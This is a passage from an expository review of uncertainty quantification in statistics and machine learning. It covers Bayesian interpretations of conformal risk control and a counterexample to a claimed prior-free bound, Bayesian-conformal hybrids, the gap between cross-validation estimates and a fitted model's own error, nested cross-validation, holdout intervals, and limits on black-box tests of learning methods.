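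4. Give the widths a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which every way of dividing the range into five parts is equally likely. The bound becomes a random quantity, L⁺.
5. Among the settings of the software, choose the least cautious one for which L⁺ is below the target with 95% probability.

Each gap has an average width of 1/5, so the mean of L⁺ is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.35. With a target of 0.4, a user who looks only at the mean would accept this setting, even though L⁺ has a 34% probability of exceeding 0.4. L⁺ is below 0.63 with 95% probability.

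Conformal methods use only the mean of L⁺. For n calibration cases and a largest loss B, this mean is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1). Conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction to graded losses, picks the least cautious setting that keeps the mean below the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of m scores, the mean is 1 − k/(m + 1). Keeping that below α gives the usual choice of k.

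Snell and Griffiths compared the rules in 10,000 trials on simulated data and 10,000 on MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The simulation used ten calibration cases and a target of 0.4 for the expected loss. Each photograph trial used 1,000 images for calibration and 3,952 for testing. They wanted at most 5% of trials to exceed the target.

| Rule | Trials above target, simulation | Trials above target, photographs | Average number of labels, photographs |
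| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal risk control (mean of L⁺) | 20.9% | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Two-level guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality | not included | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| L⁺ below target with 95% probability | 0.1% | 5.1% | 3.04 |

The method works best on the photographs, where its failure rate is close to the intended 5% and its lists are only 4% longer than those of conformal risk control. With ten cases, it is far more cautious than intended. Its expected loss averaged 0.176, less than half of what the target allowed, because step 3 assumes the worst within every gap and the gaps are wide.

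Hoeffding's inequality is also a weak baseline, since its bounds are loose when misses are rare. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) compared the Bayesian rule with a sharper inequality, using a miss as the loss and 200 calibration cases. The Bayesian rule's intervals were only 3% shorter than those from the sharper inequality.

### The Beta law again

When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of m scores, k of the losses are 0 and the other m − k are 1. The loss added at the end is also 1, so L⁺ is the total width of the last m + 1 − k gaps. Under the Dirichlet distribution, 1 − L⁺ then follows Beta(k, m + 1 − k), the same distribution that sampling theory gives for the coverage of the fitted model.

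A user with 1,000 calibration points who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% probability takes the 916th smallest score under both sampling theory and the Bayesian theory of Snell and Griffiths. In sampling theory, the 95% means that this choice gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of possible calibration sets. Snell and Griffiths hold the scores fixed and treat the gaps between their percentiles as uncertain, so the 95% refers to the user's own calibration set. Lou and Luo explain that the two theories agree because the gaps follow a Dirichlet distribution exactly under repeated sampling.

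The agreement between the posterior probability and the sampling guarantee is a reason to be suspicious of the Bayesian reading. A posterior probability normally changes when the data are surprising, but this one, like the sampling guarantee, stays the same whatever the calibration errors are.

### Does the bound hold for every prior?

Snell and Griffiths defend the reading with a theorem. It states that, for any prior, the posterior probability that the expected loss is at most b is no smaller than the probability that L⁺ is at most b. If that were true, the agent's experience could only make her more confident that the expected loss is at most b.

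A small example contradicts it. Suppose she chooses a margin, then tests it on 29 sales, and every price falls inside it. All the losses are 0, so L⁺ is the width of the last gap, which is at most 10% with probability 1 − 0.9²⁹, or 95.3%. According to the theorem, the probability that coverage is 90% or more, given these data, must then be at least 95.3% under every prior.

Based on her experience with similar margins, she puts 99% of her prior on a coverage of exactly 85% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all values from 0 to 100%. Twenty-nine successes in a row have a probability of 0.9% if coverage is 85%, and 3.3% on average over the even spread. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability is still 96.4% that coverage is exactly 85%, and only 3.5% that it is at least 90%.

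An appendix to the paper requires the prior to be expressive enough to allow for the observed losses, and the 1% spread over all values ensures that. But the proof needs the distribution of the gaps after the losses are known, and it wrongly uses the Dirichlet distribution, which the preceding lemma establishes only for the gaps before the losses are known. The difference is clearest when the prior puts all its probability on one loss distribution, because the percentiles of the observed losses can then be calculated exactly, which leaves no uncertainty about the gaps.

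Lou and Luo repeat the claim about every prior, and the same example counts against their version. But they also derive the weights from one particular prior, which is a better foundation. This prior is the limit of a family called Dirichlet process priors. Its posterior, the Bayesian bootstrap, puts random weights on the observed cases and none on unobserved values. Adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss gives L⁺. A user who accepts both the prior and the added case can read the 95% as a probability that applies to her own calibration set. Other users can still rely on the sampling guarantee, which is exact for misses. For graded losses, the Dirichlet lemma does not prove even the sampling guarantee, because the true gaps and the observed losses depend on each other. The 5.1% failure rate on photographs is encouraging, though.

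In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to treating conformal prediction as Bayesian inference. They place it in the tradition of Fisher's fiducial argument and a rule that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968, which says that the next value is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between the values seen so far. Using a theorem by David Lane and William Sudderth, they show that no proper prior (one with a total probability of 1) yields this rule at every sample size.

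They regard the rule as harmless at a single sample size, but requiring it to hold whatever the data are leads to a contradiction even at one size. Suppose a proper prior made the second draw equally likely to lie above or below the first, whatever the first was. For any level c, the chance that the first draw exceeds c and the second exceeds the first would be half the chance that the first exceeds c. Because the draws are interchangeable, it would also be half the chance that both exceed c. So whenever the first draw exceeds c, the second must exceed c too. This holds for every c, and also with the draws swapped, so the two would always be equal, which is impossible for continuous data. A similar argument works for any number of draws.

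Someone with a proper prior who sees a surprisingly high first value will expect the next one to be lower. Dirichlet weights instead give every gap the same expected probability, so for continuous losses no proper prior can have them as its posterior for every data set. The flat prior for μ is an exception only because its total weight is infinite.

Datta and colleagues conclude that conformal guarantees work well as a final check on predictions, but that users should not update them like beliefs or carry them over to new conditions. Results by Lou and Luo support the warning about new conditions. When they made hard cases more common after calibration on images of clothing, the rule of Snell and Griffiths exceeded its target in every trial. In a simulated shift, its failure rate rose from 28% with ten calibration cases to 100% with 250, because more data concentrated the posterior on the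 wrong distribution. Reweighting the clothing images reduced the failure rate to 6.5%, or to 28% when the method estimated the weights from less suitable information.

### Conformal guarantees for Bayesian models

A user who doesn't fully trust a model and prior can still use them, with conformal prediction to set the final interval. Fong and Holmes run full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as the score. For each candidate price, the agent adds an imaginary sale at that price to the data, updates the model, and computes the density of every sale. The agent keeps the price unless the imaginary sale's density is among the lowest 5%. Average coverage is then at least 95%, even if the model and the prior are both wrong.

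Fong and Holmes avoid refitting the model for every candidate price by reusing one set of parameter values drawn from the original posterior. To account for an imaginary sale at price y, they weight each value of θ by the probability of that price under θ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) adapts this kind of hybrid method to estimating how closely a quantum state matches the intended one.

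The approach also works for groups with few data. In a hierarchical model, the agent's estimates for one district also use sales from the others. If she ranks each candidate only against sales in its own district, average coverage still reaches the target in every district, and the information from other districts can make the intervals shorter.

Deliu and Liseo tested such hybrids on 20 observations, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7. With a standard noninformative prior, ordinary 90% Bayesian intervals did as well as the conformal ones. With strong priors that contradicted the data, the Bayesian intervals fell below 90% coverage, while the conformal ones stayed above it but became wider. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior mean was near 0.7. The review also explains a theorem by Peter Hoff that supports using the prior in this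 way. Under general conditions, full conformal prediction with a posterior predictive score gives prediction sets with the smallest expected size, averaged over the prior, of all methods with at least the same coverage for every distribution.

These hybrids of Bayesian and conformal prediction combine the prior's information with average coverage, but they do not provide both kinds of guarantee for the data in hand. Full conformal prediction has no distribution-free guarantee for the fitted model, even with a Bayesian score. The split version that Deliu and Liseo describe is safer here. The agent measures her calibration errors from the Bayesian model's predicted mean. Coverage then follows the Beta law, so she can raise the threshold to get a two-level guarantee.

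The conformal step also changes the posterior probability of the interval. In the earlier example, the analyst's model sets the standard deviation to 1 when it is really 1.5. With plenty of data, her Bayesian 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of the mean, and the conformal one extends 2.94. Under her model, the conformal interval has a 99.7% probability of containing the next draw, although it will contain only 95% of them. Fong and Holmes suggest using such a difference as an informal check on the model, and here it would give her reason to stop trusting the 99.7% figure.

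## Estimating the error rate of one fitted model or of the method that produced it

Instead of relying on a guarantee, a user can test a model on cases whose outcomes she knows and count the mistakes. The result may estimate the error rate of her fitted model or of the method that produced it, and the common ways of counting do not always estimate the one she needs.

Choose a loss for each new case, such as the squared distance between predicted and actual price, or 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The error of the fitted model is the average loss on new cases with the training data D held fixed:

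err(D) = E[ loss on a new case | D ].

The expected error of the method is the mean of this number over all training sets of the same size n:

err_n = E[ err(D) ].

If the loss is 1 whenever a prediction set misses, err(D) equals 1 − cov(D), and err_n is one minus the average coverage.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, observe that err(D) matters most to someone who deploys a particular model, and err_n to a researcher who compares methods. A health ministry whose 400 hospitals each train their own model would also want err_n. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that people often treat the two questions as interchangeable. Researchers may test one fitted logistic regression model on one set of new cases and then conclude that logistic regression as a method performs well on that problem.

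### Cross-validation

The estate agent can't estimate her model's error on new sales by averaging its errors on the 200 sales she fitted it to. As *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains, that average is usually too low because the noise in those sales influenced both the fit and the evaluation. For least squares with 100 records, 20 normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1, the mean squared error is about 0.80 on the training data and 1.25 on new cases.

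Cross-validation avoids this by never testing a rule on a record used to train it. The agent divides her sales into folds, as in CV+, here ten folds of 20. For each fold, she fits a rule to the other 180 sales and computes its losses on the 20 in the fold. She then averages all 200 losses.

Each rule is fitted to only 180 sales, so if the method improves with more data, the average tends to be slightly too high for a model fitted to all 200. A larger problem is that the agent has tested ten rules, none of which is the one she will use.

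### Why the estimate misses a model's good or bad luck

Suppose a model is fitted to ten draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and predicts the sample mean m for every new draw. If m differs from the true mean by e, the model's mean squared error is 1 + e². This error averages 1.1 over samples but is 1.4 when m is two standard errors off, so the method's average error can understate the error of one fitted model.

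Suppose the analyst cross-validates by leaving out one draw at a time. The mean of the other nine differs from the omitted draw by 10/9 of that draw's distance from m, the mean of all ten. The cross-validation estimate therefore depends only on how the draws are spread around m, and for normal data this spread is independent of the error in m. The estimate averages 1.11 whether m equals the true mean or is two standard errors away from it.

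Bates and colleagues prove the same for least squares with any number of features. They assume that the outcomes really are a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise of constant variance, and that the loss is squared error. Given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is then independent of the fitted model's own error. The proof has three steps:

1. The fitted model's error depends on the outcomes only through the fitted coefficients, because it equals the noise variance plus a term for how far these are from the true ones.
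2. Adding a linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes changes every fold's coefficients by the same amount and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. One can therefore subtract the fitted line from the outcomes without changing the estimate, so the estimate depends only on the residuals, the distances of the outcomes from that line.
3. In this model, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are independent given the inputs, a classical result.

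Suppose a second agent has 200 flats with exactly the same features but different prices. The second agent's cross-validation result estimates the first agent's error as well as the first agent's own result does. The same argument applies to bootstrap estimates of prediction error and to Mallows' C_p, a formula that corrects the training error for the number of coefficients.

How much this matters depends on how widely the errors of fitted models vary. For 100 records and 20 features, the formulas in the proofs by Bates and colleagues give these errors a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.09. About 99% of their variance comes from noise in the outcomes and only 1% from the inputs, so the correlation between the leave-one-out estimate and the fitted model's own error can't exceed about 0.11. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so it is typically off by about 0.20 as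 an estimate of the method's error and 0.22 as an estimate of the fitted model's. The agent loses only a little precision by using it for her own model, but she can't use it to find out whether her model is one of the worse ones.

Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, found the same pattern in simulations with 90 records, ten features and absolute instead of squared error. Over 1,000 data sets, the cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the fitted models' errors averaged 0.851, but the two were almost independent. They compare this to using a sample mean to predict the mean of a future sample. The prediction is right on average, but it contains no information about how far the future sample's mean will deviate from the population mean.

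Outside least squares, the cross-validation estimate is only approximately independent of the fitted model's own error. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the correlation between them was small but somewhat larger for logistic regression, and cross-validation tracked the model's own error weakly when the method penalised large coefficients. As the amount of data grows with the number of features fixed, the distinction between the model's error and the method's stops mattering in practice, because the errors of different fitted models converge faster than the estimate becomes precise.

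### Ninety records and a thousand features

A confidence interval for the error is harder to get right than the estimate. The usual 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the average of the n held-out losses. The standard error is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √n, a formula that assumes the losses are independent.

Bates and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 90 records and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The outcomes were binary, and the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The nominal 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

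The losses are not independent, because each record also helps to train the rules that predict the others. In this example, the true variance of the estimate was about 2.65 times what the usual formula gave, even though the average correlation between pairs of losses was less than 2%. With 90 losses there are 4,005 pairs, so small correlations add up. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation allows no unbiased estimate of the variance of its error estimate.

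In the main simulations of the same setting, the ordinary intervals missed the fitted model's error in 28% of trials and the method's expected error in 30%, so confusion between the two targets does not explain the misses.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance of a cross-validation estimate into one part due to the random draw of the data and another due to the random division into folds. Repeating cross-validation with new folds reduces only the part due to the division. The usual variance formula leaves out the terms that arise because each record is used to train rules that are tested on other records. In large samples these terms vanish if the method minimises the same loss that the analyst reports, but this result is little help when there are eleven times as many features as records.

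They also argue that, to a first approximation, the variance of the estimate does not depend on the number of folds, contrary to the common advice that using many folds increases it. Under conditions they consider normal for a well-behaved method, leaving out one record at a time gives the smallest variance.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, study how accurately cross-validation estimates the fitted model's own error in the worst case over all distributions. For any method that minimises the number of training errors, the worst-case mean squared error of cross-validation with k folds is at least of order √k/n, compared with order 1/n for a separate test set of n cases. For some methods, cross-validation is no better than testing on a single fold.

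One of their test cases is a rule that always predicts the more common label in the training data. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every fitted model is wrong half the time. But if 100 records contain exactly 50 of each label, leaving one out puts its label in the minority, so the rule gets every held-out case wrong and the estimate is 100% instead of 50%. This happens in 8% of samples. Across all samples, the typical error of the estimate is 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for a test on 100 fresh cases. O'Connell and Speiser exclude such cases by assuming that the joint effects of several records are small. Nachum and colleagues show that three folds are enough to restore the 1/n rate for this rule.

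### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues correct the width of the interval by checking cross-validation against data it has not used. With ten folds, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine. Call the estimate a.
2. Fit the model to all nine folds and compute its average loss b on the fold set aside.
3. Record the squared difference (a − b)².
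4. Estimate how much b varies by chance, using the variance of the losses in the fold set aside divided by their number.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The fold set aside is independent of the other nine, so the chance error in b is unrelated to the error in a. If err is the true error of the model fitted in step 2, then

E(a − err)² = E(a − b)² − E(b − err)².

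The procedure estimates both terms on the right, and their difference shows how far the cross-validation estimate typically is from a fitted model's error. After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root of this difference replaces the usual standard error. With 200 random divisions, the procedure needs about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. This took about ten seconds for the example with 90 records, but would be impractical for a large neural network.

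The next table gives the share of nominal 90% intervals that missed the fitted model's own error, so the target is 10%. The crime and crop data are real. Bates and colleagues drew small samples from them and used the remaining records to measure the true error.

| Data | Ordinary cross-validation | Nested cross-validation | Width of nested intervals relative to ordinary ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
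| Simulated, 90 records, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Simulated, 100 records, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities | 24% | 14% | 2.8 |
| Crime rates, 100 communities | 17% | 9% | 1.5 |
| Crop type, 50 records | 14% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Crop type, 100 records | 12% | 9% | 1.5 |

The interval can cover the fitted model's error, even though its centre is nearly independent of that error, because it is centred on what is typical for the method and is wide enough to allow for the spread among fitted models. Its 90% coverage is an average over training sets, like the average coverage of a prediction interval. Bates and colleagues say they chose the fitted model's error as the target because the identity above makes it possible. Intervals for the method's expected error could be narrower, but Bates and colleagues did not know how to construct them in the same way.

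Cai and colleagues estimate the method's expected error with the smaller training sets that cross-validation uses. They repeat cross-validation on bootstrap samples, which draw records from the data with replacement. Dividing a bootstrap sample can put copies of one record in both the training and the test set, which makes the errors look too small, so they divide the original records first and resample afterwards. They also separate the variation between bootstrap samples from the noise of the random divisions, which reduces the work from about 80,000 fits to 8,000. Many other corrections exist, and Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compare 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems.

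### Twelve errors in 400 cases

A user who can spare some data has a much simpler way to estimate the error rate of one fitted model. Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,600 cases and keeps 400 others, a holdout set, out of training and out of every decision about the model. The classifier gets 12 of the 400 wrong, or 3%.

With the model fixed, each holdout case is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of an error, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval contains every error rate at which the observed number of errors would not be too surprising. For 12 errors in 400 cases, it runs from about 1.6%, where a model would make 12 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, to about 5.2%, where it would make 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

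The training data, the classifier and its true error rate are fixed. Only the choice of the 400 cases is random, and the 95% refers to other holdout sets on which the company might have tested the same classifier. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases come from the same source, but nothing else about their distribution or about how the company trained the classifier. It is a two-level guarantee, like those for held-out calibration.

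The interval applies only to this classifier. The 400 cases were all used to test one fitted model, so they provide a sample of only one for judging the training method. A different set of 1,600 training cases might have produced a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time.

A user with a small holdout set can use cross-validation to estimate a fitted model's error more precisely. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a weighted average of the holdout result for one model and the average result over many other random splits of the same data. The holdout result gets more weight when it is precise, and the average over splits gets more when the models differ little in their true errors. The average over splits helps even if it is unrelated to how far this model's error is from the typical error, because it provides an estimate of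 the typical error, much as a prior would.

In a test on bicycle rentals, they trained a random forest on 80 hourly records and held out 220. The true mean squared error averaged 17,665. The holdout estimate was off by 2,050 on average and the cross-validation estimate by 2,040, while two versions of the combination were off by 1,925 and 1,940. The gain is modest, but at other splits, where one of the two estimates was clearly worse, the combination did about as well as the better one. The combination's nominal 95% intervals covered the model's error in 93% to 96% of trials on these data, but in as few as 85% in one set of simulations.

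### What a black-box test can establish about a method

Luo and Barber ask how well the expected error of a method can be tested without making assumptions about the method. They allow a black-box test to run the method any number of times on real, resampled or invented data, and to examine the fitted models, but not to analyse the method's code. Cross-validation is a test of this kind. The test should certify that err_n is below some threshold τ, and the chance of a false certificate must be at most α for every method and every distribution.

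Let N be the number of available records, n the training size of interest, R the method's actual expected error and R_max the largest error that any prediction rule could have. For a bounded loss, and apart from a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows, the probability that a valid test certifies the method is at most

α · ( 1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ) )^(N/n).

If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared errors in price, the probability that a test certifies a method is never more than α. A test could do as well by ignoring the data and certifying methods at random with probability α.

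The bound comes from an argument like the one about two nearly identical markets. Suppose the agent counts a prediction as an error when it is off by more than £30,000, and her method, trained on 200 sales, never makes one. A second method behaves identically unless the training data include a flat with one exact floor area, in which case it returns absurd prices for everything. If one flat in about 1,900 has that floor area, one training set in ten will contain such a flat, so the second method has an expected error of 10%.

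With 201 sales, there is a 90% chance that none of them has the fatal floor area. In that case the test can't distinguish the good method from the bad one, because a finite number of runs will almost certainly never include that exact value. A test that certifies the good method with probability p therefore certifies the bad one with probability at least 0.9·p. If the probability of a false certificate must stay below 5%, p can be at most 5.6%.

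The bound gives these values for a threshold of 10%, α = 5% and R_max = 100%:

| Available records divided by training size | Highest chance of certifying a method with no errors | Highest chance of certifying a method with 5% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 25 | 70% | 19% |

A very wasteful test comes close to this limit. The analyst cuts the data into batches of n + 1 records, trains on n records in each batch and tests on the one left over. Each batch gives one independent trial of the method, so Wilks's sample sizes apply. To conclude with 95% confidence that the method's expected error is below 10%, the agent needs 29 batches without an error, or 5,829 sales. To reach the same conclusion about one fitted model, she needs 200 sales for training and 29 for the holdout set. Luo and Barber's theorem shows that even clever resampling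 can hardly reduce the number of sales needed to test the method.

Comparing two methods is equally hard. A researcher who claims that a new method beats an old one, based on one data set not much larger than the training size, is relying on assumptions about both methods. Such a claim can still be reasonable despite the theorem, because the second method in the example is as contrived as the clock, and few analysts would expect least squares to behave like it. But the claim then rests partly on what analysts know about the method, and they may know little about a large neural network.

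### How much stability would help

Algorithmic stability seems the natural assumption to add, since it rules out methods that fail because of one record. Luo and Barber measure it by β, the average change in the loss on a new case when one training record is removed. They show that a single model's error differs from the method's expected error by at most 2nβ on average.

If β is much smaller than 1/n, all fitted models have nearly the same error rate, and the agent can evaluate the method by testing one of them on a holdout set. With 200 sales, β must be very small. Even if removing a sale changes the verdict on only one new flat in 10,000, the bound still allows the models' error rates to differ by four percentage points on average.

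A weaker assumption does not help. If the test must be valid for every method with β up to 2/n (1% for 200 sales and a loss of 0 or 1), the limit on its power is the same as without any stability assumption. In this setting, stability is useful only when it is strong enough to make the difference between the fitted model and the method unimportant. Kim and Barber's result on testing stability implies that the agent cannot confirm with a black-box test that her method is that stable.

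### Refitting on all the data

The two papers seem to disagree about data splitting because they consider different final models. Luo and Barber consider a user who deploys the model she tested, and they call evaluating that model easy when a holdout set is available. Bates and colleagues consider a user who refits on all the data after the test. They prove that data splitting, like cross-validation, then estimates the method's expected error more precisely than the error of the final model.

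In the example of the 400 cases, the interval from 1.6% to 5.2% applies to the classifier trained on the other 1,600. If the company retrains on all 2,000, the new classifier will have different parameters and a different error rate, and no cases will be left to test it on. It will probably be better, because most methods improve with more data. But applying the old interval to it requires assuming that this method does improve, or at least that its error changes little from one training set to the next.

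For well-behaved methods the mistake is small. In the least-squares example with 20 features, with 80 records for training, 20 for testing and a refit on all 100, the usual standard error of the test result averages about 0.43. To measure how far the test result typically falls from the refitted model's error, it should be about 0.46, because the two models' errors vary by chance with their training data and the refitted model has more data. Bates and colleagues also consider the undercoverage caused by refitting a minor concern in practice. Data-splitting intervals are already very wide in such small samples, about twice as wide as ordinary cross-validation intervals in most of their experiments.

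The company can avoid the assumption by deploying the classifier it tested, but it then gives up any improvement from training on the extra 400 cases. For least squares with 20 features, training on 1,600 cases instead of 2,000 raises the expected squared error by about a quarter of one percent. A method that is still improving quickly at 2,000 cases would lose more, and the company might then prefer to refit and test the new model on the next few hundred cases whose outcomes it learns.
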